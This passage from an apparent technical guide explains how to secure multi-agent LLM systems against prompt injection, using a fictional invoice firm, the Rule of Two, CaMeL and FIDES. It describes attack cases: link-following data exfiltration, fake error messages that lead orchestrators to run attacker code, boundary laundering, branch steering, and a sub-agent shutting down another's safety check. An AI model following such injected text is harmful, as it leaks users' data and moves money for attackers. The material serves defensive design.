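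A low-water mark policy lets a program read low-integrity content but then lowers the program to that level. One version also lowers any file the program then modifies. With only two levels, this version is essentially the tracing procedure, where "marked" is the lower level. MITRE warned that careless use could bring every program and file down to the lowest level, as happened to the invoice system. It also noted that the version that lowers files reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them. The trace is therefore useful for diagnosis, but the finished design should enforce something closer to strict integrity.

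Strict integrity puts many files out of a program's reach. If the firm applied it literally, the Payment Agent could never use an amount that arrived by email, and the firm would pay no invoices. A working system has to let some low-integrity information through after a check, and the designer has to decide what form that information may take.

### The lethal trifecta

Biba's levels address sabotage, but an attacker may prefer to steal data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identified three capabilities that together make theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker uses the untrusted content to instruct the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that had all three capabilities. It could read both private repositories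 and public issues, which anyone can file, and it could create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed the private material.

External communication is the hardest of the three to recognise. An agent can leak data without an email tool, because a request for a web page or an image can carry the data in its address. Anthropic had limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had entered or that a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul exploited this in July 2026 with a website that offered one link per letter and asked Claude to spell out the user's profile by following the links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

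Willison nevertheless considers the outward channel the easiest of the three to remove without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outbound requests, though OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still affect the accuracy of a response. For the invoice firm, restricting the addresses the Web Checker may open would make the supplier records harder to steal, but it would not stop the fraudulent payment, because that attack doesn't need to leak any data.

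### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to cover harmful actions. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta recommends that, until researchers can make models detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Meta illustrates the permitted pairs with an email assistant and three other agents.

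| Pair | How the email assistant gives up the other property | Other example |
|---|---|---|
| AB | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |
| AC | It has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | A research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox with no saved sessions |
| BC | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An internal coding agent that filters its sources by author |

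An agent may change pairs during a session if the change breaks the attack path. For example, it might browse the internet without access to private data, then permanently disable external communication before accessing internal systems.

If a task needs all three properties and cannot be split by starting a new session with a fresh context window, Meta allows it only under supervision, meaning approval by a person or "another reliable means of validation". This safeguard is only as reliable as the supervisor. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each received, during a coding session, one permission prompt that had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Someone who approves two changes of bank details a week may be more careful than a developer who clicks through prompts all day, but a firm shouldn't assume so without testing.

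Anthropic's study also supported the company's own alternative, an "auto mode" that decides on permissions without asking the user. Anthropic estimated that it would have blocked 89% of the same actions. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios all failed against three current Claude models in this mode. Such results, if they hold up, would weaken the case for the rule, which Meta presents as a response to models that can't reliably resist injection. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop, for example, a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as a routine step before testing. Until there is stronger evidence, it is safer to design systems around limiting what an exposed agent holds.

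### Applying the rule to the whole graph

Meta worded the rule for an agent in a session, so a designer might apply it to each agent separately. The invoice system passes that review, but an outsider can still redirect a payment.

| Agent | Judged alone | After tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Mail Reader | AB: reads strangers' emails in a private mailbox | ABC: its reports can lead to a payment |
| Web Checker | AC: reads web pages and sends web requests | ABC: the Planner can send it supplier records |
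| Planner | B: sees supplier records and takes requests from staff | ABC: it receives outside content and directs the agents that act |
| Ledger Agent | BC: reads and changes supplier records | ABC: its assignments can originate in an email |
| Payment Agent | BC: uses the firm's bank account | ABC: its assignments can originate in an email |

The separate review wrongly treats a message from another agent as trustworthy input and a message to another agent as harmless output. The Mail Reader passes only if the review also overlooks the notes file. A strict reviewer would count writing to that file as changing state and fail the Mail Reader, but few people would think of a scratch file that way.

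To correct the review, the designer traces all three properties. Property A spreads forwards from outside content, as in the marking procedure. Property B spreads forwards from private data, because an agent that receives the data can leak it. Property C spreads backwards from the tools, because an agent that can direct another can use that agent's tools. A quicker, more cautious method is to treat all agents that exchange free text as one agent and add up their properties.

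*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives this a formal basis by proving that two agents can each be safe on every input while the system they form is not. The proof uses pairs constructed for the purpose and doesn't show how common such pairs are. The paper also describes a system of agents as a bigger agent, which is the view the quicker method takes.

Ji and colleagues describe a form of this problem that existed before language models, in which two Android apps colluded to steal a user's Gmail credentials. One app could read the credentials and the other could send them over the internet. Their system, SEAgent, follows each task across agents, tools and databases while it runs and blocks paths that break a policy. It stopped every attack in the benchmarks they used. But they assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier, which the invoice firm can't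 assume because its threat model includes a company-lookup tool with a hostile description.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes checking combinations of actions. The system records the types of action taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a combination on a list of forbidden ones. The paper proves that no sequence of individually permitted actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, provided that the list includes at least one pair of actions necessary for each such outcome. The list must also stay fixed during the session, and the system must check actions one at a time so that two agents can't complete a forbidden combination by acting simultaneously.

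The invoice firm could forbid any session from both changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier. This would do little to stop an attacker, because the record changes when the email arrives and the payment happens days or weeks later, when the invoice falls due. The Rule of Two has the same gap if a designer relies on fresh sessions to satisfy it. A new session clears the context window but not the supplier records or the notes file. Anything a marked agent wrote there still carries property A into every later session that reads it, so the designer has to keep the mark on the store.

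### Objections and stated limits

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers state changes, which his own trifecta omits. On reflection, he objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", since an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm without access to private data. He noted that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

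Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B may change only things that don't matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Defining B this way answers the objection, but the rule now depends on the designer recognising every sensitive system. The notes file, for example, contains no secrets and controls no money, but it is sensitive because the Payment Agent reads it and a false standing instruction there can redirect a payment.

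Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says that satisfying it isn't enough on its own. A user may blindly confirm a warning, and some useful agents run in the background, where asking a person is impractical. The rule also isn't meant to cover an agent's mistakes, excessive privileges, or what Meta calls lower-consequence results of injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response.

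That last exclusion is reasonable for an assistant that answers one person, but in a multi-agent system, one agent's response is another agent's input. The most serious attack on the invoice firm begins with misinformation in the Mail Reader's report. The Rule of Two limits what a captured agent can do but does not stop a forged record, so the firm still has to check the facts that an honest agent reports.

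### What the invoice system must lose

The firm wants the trace from an outside attacker to stop at the Mail Reader and the Web Checker. Those two will always read strangers' text, so the firm has to cut the links that lead onwards from them and remove the permissions that make the remaining agents dangerous. The supplier records still hold whatever marked agents wrote before the change, so they stay marked until someone has checked the bank details against a source outside the system.

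Cutting every link would also stop the firm from processing invoices, so narrower channels will have to replace some of them. The system must lose these links:

- The shared notes file, for all five agents.
- Free text from the Mail Reader to the Planner.
- Free text from the Web Checker to the Planner.
- Free text from the Planner to the Web Checker, which could carry supplier records out of the firm.

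It must also lose these permissions:

- The Web Checker may no longer open an address that came from a supplier's email or that an agent composed. The first kind lets one attacker supply both sources, and the second can carry stolen data.
- The Ledger Agent may no longer change bank details on the Planner's request alone. This also blocks the employee who has no right to change them.
- The Ledger Agent may no longer release records of suppliers other than the one whose invoice is due.
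- The Payment Agent may no longer pay an account number just because the Planner supplied it.

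## Separating exposed agents from privileged ones

The invoice firm now has a list of links to cut and permissions to remove, but its agents still have to work on the same invoices. Two agents are separate if an attacker who takes over one gains nothing that belongs to the other, whatever either model does. Giving the agents different names and instructions doesn't achieve this.

### What has to be separate

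Agents can share five things, and each can give an attacker a route from an exposed agent to a privileged one.

| Separate for each agent | What can happen if two agents share it | What enforces the separation |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The privileged agent reads the attacker's text directly | The program that assembles each model's input |
| Memory and files | The exposed agent leaves text that the privileged one reads later | Access rules on the store |
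| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | A captured agent uses the other's authority | A login service that gives each agent its own key |
| Execution environment | Code that one agent runs reads the other's files or alters its tools | The operating system, or separate virtual machines |
| Network access | A captured agent sends data out or reaches internal services | A firewall outside the agent's environment |

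Everything in the last column is ordinary software, because an injected sentence may override a model's instructions. If the program that runs the Mail Reader doesn't give it a payment tool, no email can make it send a payment.

Jing, Hu and colleagues' survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), traces prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning to a loss of isolation at some boundary, and argues that software, rather than prompts, should enforce these boundaries. For multi-agent systems, it suggests that dividing memory and privileges may be more robust than filtering prompts. NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* likewise advises dividing an application by level of trust and criticises organisations that rely on guardrails within the model.

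Two roles that share a context window are not separate. Suppose the firm merged the Mail Reader and the Payment Agent into one model, told to act first as a mail reader and then as a payments clerk. The supplier's email would still be in the context window when the second role began, so it could influence the payment. Withholding the payment tool during the first role would only delay the attack. Clearing the context window between roles would prevent the attack, provided that no summary of the email survived. Two agents can run on the same model and still be separate if each has its own context window, although they will share the model's weaknesses.

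### What a sub-agent inherits

Many agent frameworks let an agent create sub-agents while it works. Each sub-agent has its own session, so it can look separate from its parent when it isn't. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, a sub-agent could receive its parent's chat history and tool settings, fall back on its parent's login credentials and use nearly all the available tools. An injection in the parent's context therefore reached every sub-agent created this way.

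In one demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. The main agent then created a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When someone sent the sub-agent the keyword, it read the file.

Removing the injection from the parent doesn't remove it from a sub-agent that already has a copy. Cai and colleagues also got one sub-agent to shut down another running alongside it, which would be dangerous if the second were doing a safety check. They reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other vendors, so changing the model is unlikely to fix them. They mainly tested one version of OpenClaw with command-line access switched on, and other configurations may behave differently.

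Hermes and Agent Zero start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so the sub-agent inherits only what the parent includes. Cai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the frameworks having fewer features. This protection was not a deliberate security measure, so a later version could remove it without anyone noticing.

A safer default is to start a sub-agent with nothing and give it only what is listed for its role. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that software consults before every tool call. Nobody can change a sub-agent's entry once the sub-agent exists, and a parent can't grant a power it lacks. The last restriction matters most for exposed agents. A captured Mail Reader could write anything in a sub-agent's instructions, but it couldn't give the sub-agent the power to make payments, because it lacks that power itself.

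### Precedents in ordinary software

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, once handled network traffic in a process with full control of the machine. Its developers split the server in two. A process with few rights now handles data from people who haven't logged in yet, and it has to request specific operations, such as checking a password, from a small privileged process. An attacker who exploits a bug in the exposed process doesn't automatically gain control of the machine.

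Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, applies the same idea to web pages. Its site isolation feature runs pages from different websites in separate processes with restricted access to the computer. A malicious page that takes over its own process must still get past another barrier to reach a page from the user's bank.

Both designs assume that the exposed part will sometimes fail, and both rely on the operating system to keep the processes apart. With agents, the designer also has to control what the privileged model reads, because the model may follow any instruction in that text, whereas OpenSSH's privileged process is conventional code that accepts a short list of requests.

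### Six patterns for separating agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to separate exposed agents from privileged ones. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The patterns are meant for agents with a defined job, because the researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current large language models (LLMs).

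The most restrictive pattern is the action-selector, in which a model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. For example, a shop's chatbot might send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings. Hostile text in the order database can't affect the model because the model never reads it. The user can still select any action on the list, so each one has to be safe for that user to trigger. The pattern doesn't work for tasks in which the next step depends on an earlier result.

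Plan-then-execute lets an agent see the results of its actions but makes it fix the list of actions first. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add another action, but it can change the email's contents. Even a short plan can be dangerous if its tools are too general. An assistant that has committed only to finding and moving files could still move private files to a public drive. The pattern doesn't suit work such as diagnosing a fault, where each finding determines what to try next.

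Map-reduce is for asking the same question about many documents. A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives an answer in a restricted format, such as yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the answers, or a second model does so without seeing the documents. When a system screens CVs this way, a candidate's hidden instructions can raise their own score but can't lower a rival's. The system can't make judgements that require reading two CVs side by side, and it loses any information that doesn't fit the format.

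The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, can handle longer text. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's output is stored in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing the contents. Ordinary software inserts the contents when a tool runs. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) describes a similar technique in which a fixed placeholder replaces less trusted data in the model's context.

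An attacker can still control what goes into the variable. If the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, the draft could contain confidential details from other messages it has read, or an injection aimed at the recipient's own assistant. The pattern also prevents the privileged model from reading the text, so it can forward a customer's complaint but can't decide what to do next based on the complaint's contents.

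Code-then-execute extends the dual LLM pattern by having the privileged model write a complete program before anything reads the untrusted content. The program can include loops and conditions, such as asking a manager to approve any invoice above a set amount. Untrusted content can supply false values that may determine which branch runs, but it can't add a branch. The pattern doesn't suit tasks with branches that nobody can foresee.

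Context minimisation is mainly a defence against a hostile user. The system converts the user's request into something narrow, such as a database query, and deletes the original wording before the model writes a reply. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to give them a huge discount, that instruction is no longer in the chatbot's context when it writes the quote. The customer can still influence the query, and the reply can't address anything the query left out, which would be frustrating in a long conversation.

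### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a code-then-execute system called CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a language similar to Python.
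2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables. The privileged model never sees these results.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns a structured value such as a date or an amount.
4. The interpreter records the origin of each value and who may read it. When the program calculates a new value, the interpreter carries over the records of the values it came from.
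5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. For example, it might refuse to email private data to someone with no right to see it.

Because the program exists before any tool returns outside content, an attacker can't add a tool call to it. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity. It doesn't ensure that the values the program uses are correct. If a clerk asks the system to pay a supplier's latest invoice, and the program takes the account number from an email forged to look like the supplier's, the program will run as written and pay the attacker. To prevent this, somebody has to write a policy for step 5 that rejects account numbers taken from emails.

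### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, messaging and travel. Results for CaMeL vary widely. Cai and colleagues cite 67% of tasks solved with provable security. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 29.97% of tasks when there was no attack.

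CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that processes a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't give the format, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it to get reasonable results. CaMeL would look much less useful in a test that left out the format or used a model that is poor at planning.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested attacks with and without the CaMeL defence, using a version of AgentDojo they had adapted by dividing its tools among several agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each of five models in each configuration. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The rate fell most for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%.

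No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so CaMeL had no measurable benefit for that model on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still have worked. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this warning. One filter blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise them after seeing which ones worked. Of the five defences that nearly stopped the standard attacks on that model, only Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls, withstood the revised ones.

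### Secure agents in an insecure system

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the multi-agent test all exploited the boundary between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate this using a system in which separate copies of CaMeL protect an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. A user asks the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contains a hidden instruction to also email the information to an outside address.

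The hidden instruction doesn't change the programs of the database agent or the orchestrator, because CaMeL treats it as data in both. But the orchestrator includes the summary in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats that message as the user's request, so its privileged model reads the instruction and adds an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

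The paper also proves that in any hierarchy of at least two agents with a tool that returns untrusted content, some user request will allow that content to influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass one tool's result to another tool, which most useful agents need to do.

Multi-CaMeL divides each call from one agent to another into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the same test. But it works only when each agent has a single parent, and it doesn't cover agents that share memory or communicate as equals. It also shares a flaw with CaMeL, whose interpreter can fail to track untrusted influence when an untrusted value decides whether the program changes a variable.

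An attacker can also cause harm without changing the program. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A program for such an agent might include a step for dismissing cookie notices. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. The researchers call this branch steering because the attacker chooses among branches the program already contains.

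Branch steering can cancel out most of the benefit of separation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against standard computer-use agents and 89.5% against a basic dual LLM design. Limiting in advance what each branch could do and where it could go reduced the success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. The paper introduced the benchmark itself, so the results need independent confirmation, but the fix makes sense because a branch is safe only if the designer would accept an attacker choosing it.

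### What separation costs

The main objection to strict separation is that it severely limits agents on open-ended tasks, and measurements partly support this. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator delegates industrial maintenance work to four agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 for those two models.

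Most failures occurred because the program couldn't respond to information that became available only after a tool returned its result. Separation also introduced a less obvious kind of error. When an agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the substitution.

Computer use is harder still, because the program has to cover whatever might appear on the screen. Foerster and colleagues found that programs for these tasks had an average of 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 on AgentDojo. They report that their approach retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and 28% on a single attempt.

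Separation can also make a system slower. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average AgentDojo task took 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the times were 105 and 14 seconds. *ToolFence* attributes the delay to writing the program, rewriting it after errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

Estimates of how many extra tokens isolation uses differ. *AttriGuard* found that CaMeL used over ten times as many input tokens on Gemini, whereas *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found 2.82 times as many for the median task on GPT-4o. The model and setup differed, and a few tasks with repeated rewrites could raise an average far above the median. For computer use, Foerster and colleagues measured 1.88 times as many tokens with CaMeL and 29.6 times with Fides, a similar system that consults the planning model again at every step.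 However, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that two simpler isolation designs sometimes used fewer tokens than an undefended agent, because their contexts were smaller and they needed fewer exchanges.

Most of these measurements come from researchers with a stake in the results. *AttriGuard*, *AgentSys* and *Indirect Prompt Injections* all propose competing defences, so their authors have a reason to emphasise CaMeL's drawbacks. Shumailov helped create CaMeL and co-wrote both *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. But CaMeL's supporters and competitors both report a substantial loss of usefulness, so the loss is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

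### Whether the task needs an open-ended agent

Many tasks don't need an agent that can do anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that untrusted data should rarely determine which actions an email and calendar assistant takes or in what order. Foerster and colleagues found that computer-use tasks depend less on what appears on the screen than they seem to. The losses above come from having a model write a new program for each task. A firm that does the same job every day can have a developer write and test the program once, which removes the planning delay and many of the planning errors.

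The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent converts third-party code into a strict description, with method names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent therefore never sees the documentation or examples, which are often what a programmer needs most.

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do whatever an email said. These are also the requests that a program written in advance handles worst, so strict separation is least practical for some of the tasks that most need protection. In those cases, the designer can keep the open-ended agent but remove its access to private data or its ability to act, as Meta's Rule of Two recommends.

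### Choosing a pattern

The table lists the patterns roughly from most to least restrictive. A designer can start at the top and use the first one that allows the task to be done.

| What the task requires | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Choosing from a known list of actions without reading the results | Action-selector |
| A sequence of actions that is known before the agent reads anything from outside | Plan-then-execute |
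| The same question about each of many documents | Map-reduce |
| Moving or rewriting outside text without using it to choose the next action | Dual LLM |
| Loops or conditions that someone can anticipate | Code-then-execute |
| Deciding what to do next from outside text, in ways nobody can anticipate | None of these: remove private data or the power to act |

The table omits context minimisation because it can be added to any of these patterns when the user might be hostile. One system can use different patterns for different parts of its work. For example, a web research agent can explore freely in a sandbox while the agent that uses its findings follows a fixed program.

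### The invoice system redrawn

Paying an invoice involves much the same steps every time, so the firm can use code-then-execute with a program written by its own developers. For each new email, the program does the following:

1. It starts a Mail Reader with an empty context window. The Mail Reader extracts a few fields from the invoice and shuts down.
2. It matches the invoice to an existing supplier and starts a Web Checker, which looks up that supplier in company registers chosen by the firm.
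3. It asks the Ledger Agent for that supplier's record.
4. If the details agree, it tells the Payment Agent which invoice to pay. The payment tool takes the account number from the supplier's record and doesn't accept one from any agent.

The program stops and alerts a member of staff if a step fails or an email mentions new bank details. The Planner stops assigning routine work and becomes an action-selector, which turns staff requests into jobs from a fixed list, such as checking an invoice's status. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into a request, instructions hidden in the email can at worst make the Planner select the wrong job, so every job on the list must be safe to start by mistake.

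The five agents no longer share a notes file. Each has a connection to its model and runs in its own environment with the following limits.

| Agent | Context | What its credentials allow | Other network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail Reader | One email | Reading that email | None |
| Web Checker | One supplier's name and the pages it opens | Nothing, as its browser has no saved logins | The chosen company registers |
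| Planner | One staff request and the list of jobs | Starting a job on the list | The internal job system |
| Ledger Agent | One job | Reading one supplier's record and changing fields other than bank details | The supplier database |
| Payment Agent | One invoice that has passed the checks | Paying the account on record for that supplier | The bank |

A captured Mail Reader can still report a false amount or the wrong supplier, so the firm also has to decide which fields the program accepts and how it checks them. But the Mail Reader can't add a step to the program or choose the account that receives the money. The firm does lose some flexibility. If a supplier asks to split a payment in two, the original Planner might have arranged it. The new system has no job for splitting payments, so it passes the email to a person.

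## Controlling what passes from exposed agents to privileged ones

The redrawn invoice system still depends on facts from the suppliers' emails, so the firm has to decide what the Mail Reader may report, which component receives the report, and what must be true before money leaves the bank. These decisions apply at the trust boundaries, the lines in a system that no content or request should cross without a check. A gate, which is ordinary code and not a model, does the checking.

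A gate routes work according to where its content came from, reduces each message to the facts the receiver needs, and checks that an action is authorised before it runs.

### Fixed routes and routes that a model chooses

In many multi-agent systems, the orchestrator is a model that chooses which agent works next after each step. It relies on the last agent's report, including whether the step succeeded and, if not, what went wrong. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates attacks that exploit this reliance. A web page or file contains a fake error message that suggests a remedy, and the agent that opens it passes the message on as its own report of a problem. The orchestrator, still trying to finish the user's task, then sends the remedy to an agent that can run code.

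Researchers tested three open-source frameworks with OpenAI and Google models from 2024. When the hostile content came from a web page, the systems ran the attacker's code in 45% to 64% of trials on average, depending on the orchestrator. Earlier kinds of prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems. In one run, an agent refused to write harmful code, so another agent wrote it and a third ran it. The models are old, but a newer orchestrator still has to act on reports that it can't verify.

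Having agents take turns in a preset order does not appear to solve this. Triedman and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 58% for round robin, one of the tested arrangements, which used such an order. The rates they list for the four individual models average 76.5%, so the exact figure is doubtful, but neither number is evidence that the preset order helped. The order determined only whose turn came next. Each agent could still see part of what the others had written, and the agent that ran code always got a turn.

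The invoice program fixes the order of the steps, the tool each step uses, and the fields that go to the next step, so the Mail Reader can't ask the Ledger Agent for help. Failure reports need to be restricted too, because the attacks imitated them. The Mail Reader can report a failure only by returning one of a few codes, such as "unreadable attachment", and the developers decide in advance how the program responds to each.

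When a task's route is less predictable, a model can propose the next agent while a gate blocks any handoff that isn't on a list of permitted ones. As with branch steering, each permitted handoff has to be acceptable even if an attacker picks it.

This works only if every handoff passes through the gate. In the decentralised systems that Laws and colleagues studied, no component sees the whole task. Their defence keeps a signed record of every step, which an auditor examines afterwards. The auditor detected 98% of attacks and attributed them to the right agent. That could help a marketplace expel a dishonest member, but the invoice firm would discover a diverted payment only after the bank had sent it.

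### Routing by origin

To route work by origin, the gate checks data for taint, a mark showing that untrusted content influenced it. Taint marks individual pieces of data while the system runs, unlike the tracing procedure, which marked whole agents at the design stage. The gate routes data by this mark regardless of what the content says, so an email that says "approved by finance" takes the same route as any other email.

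*SafeFlow* (2026) applies this to multi-agent systems. It labels sources, such as a tool that reads passwords, and sinks, where actions such as sending data out or running code take effect. If untrusted content reaches a planner, a router or the rules for using tools, SafeFlow treats it as an attempt to take control of the system. If two labelling methods disagree, it keeps both labels.

Labels can also belong to components. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built, bases its rules on a fixed label for every agent, tool and database. This takes less work than labelling each piece of data, but it can't distinguish between two pages that the same agent read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. The Web Checker's results from a company register would then have a different label from text on a supplier's own website.

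### How FIDES labels and checks data

Information-flow control labels data and uses software to enforce rules about where the labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that does this for agents. In the standard form of FIDES, each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

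When the system combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels:

- The result is trusted only if both pieces were trusted.
- The permitted readers of the result are those who could read both pieces, or *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂.

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

It is hard to tell which parts of a model's context influenced its answer. FIDES therefore gives each answer the combined label of everything in the context window. If the model reads one supplier's email, everything it writes afterwards in that context is labeled untrusted.

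Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two main examples:

1. A consequential action may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted.
2. Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is a permitted reader of the data.

Only the first rule would stop the fraudulent payment in the original invoice system, because the account number came from an email.

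FIDES also tries to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. Like the dual LLM design, it stores this data in variables, but only when reading it would give the context a more restrictive label. The planning model can therefore see trusted fields, such as the date and amount of a bank transaction, but not the free-text description.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent, 21 against FIDES without its policy checks, and none with the checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the researchers rejected these after inspecting them. The result also depends on their labeling, which marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out who can write to each field.

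The policy checks also blocked legitimate work. On the banking tasks, the basic agent without checks completed 98.8%, and FIDES with checks completed 52.5%. Many of these tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy is meant to prevent. Better models can recover some of the loss on other tasks. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model.

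Correct labels still leave two gaps. FIDES tracks the data an agent passes on, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may infer part of what it read. A hostile email can also control what the quarantined model writes, as it can in the dual LLM design. The agent may still send that text if the policy requires only the choice of action to be trusted.

### Why labels spread

Combining labels never removes a restriction, so untrusted data stays untrusted and the list of permitted readers can only get shorter. As agents exchange and remember results, more of the system's data becomes restricted, until the gate blocks much of the legitimate work. Researchers call this label creep. MITRE described the same problem in 1977 when it warned about careless use of the low-water mark policy.

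In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how much a better arrangement of agents can help. They simulated tasks made up of tool calls, without using a language model. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that handled the labelled data kept the label from then on. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, because a strict policy might block those calls.

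In one test, five agents performed tasks of 20 calls, four of which introduced the label. Routing everything through a central orchestrator raised the share by about five percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate, because the orchestrator picked up labels from the data it relayed and passed them on. Across nine arrangements, label creep was lower when more of the possible direct links were present (rank correlation −0.96).

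Gregory and colleagues also found less label creep when they used more agents or gave the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But each direct link between agents is another boundary to guard, and linking every pair of *n* agents takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Labels still spread in the best arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels.

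The invoice system also has a central component, but it is a program that keeps each value in its own variable, so an untrusted amount doesn't taint the supplier's record. When a model has to combine the data, one option is to estimate which inputs influenced its answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method that then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone, so the new answer can have a less restrictive label.

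### Who may remove a label

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes two ways to relax a label. Declassification releases specified sensitive information, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. The invoice firm has to endorse the amount on an invoice before paying it, and declassify a supplier's name before the Web Checker sends it to a public register.

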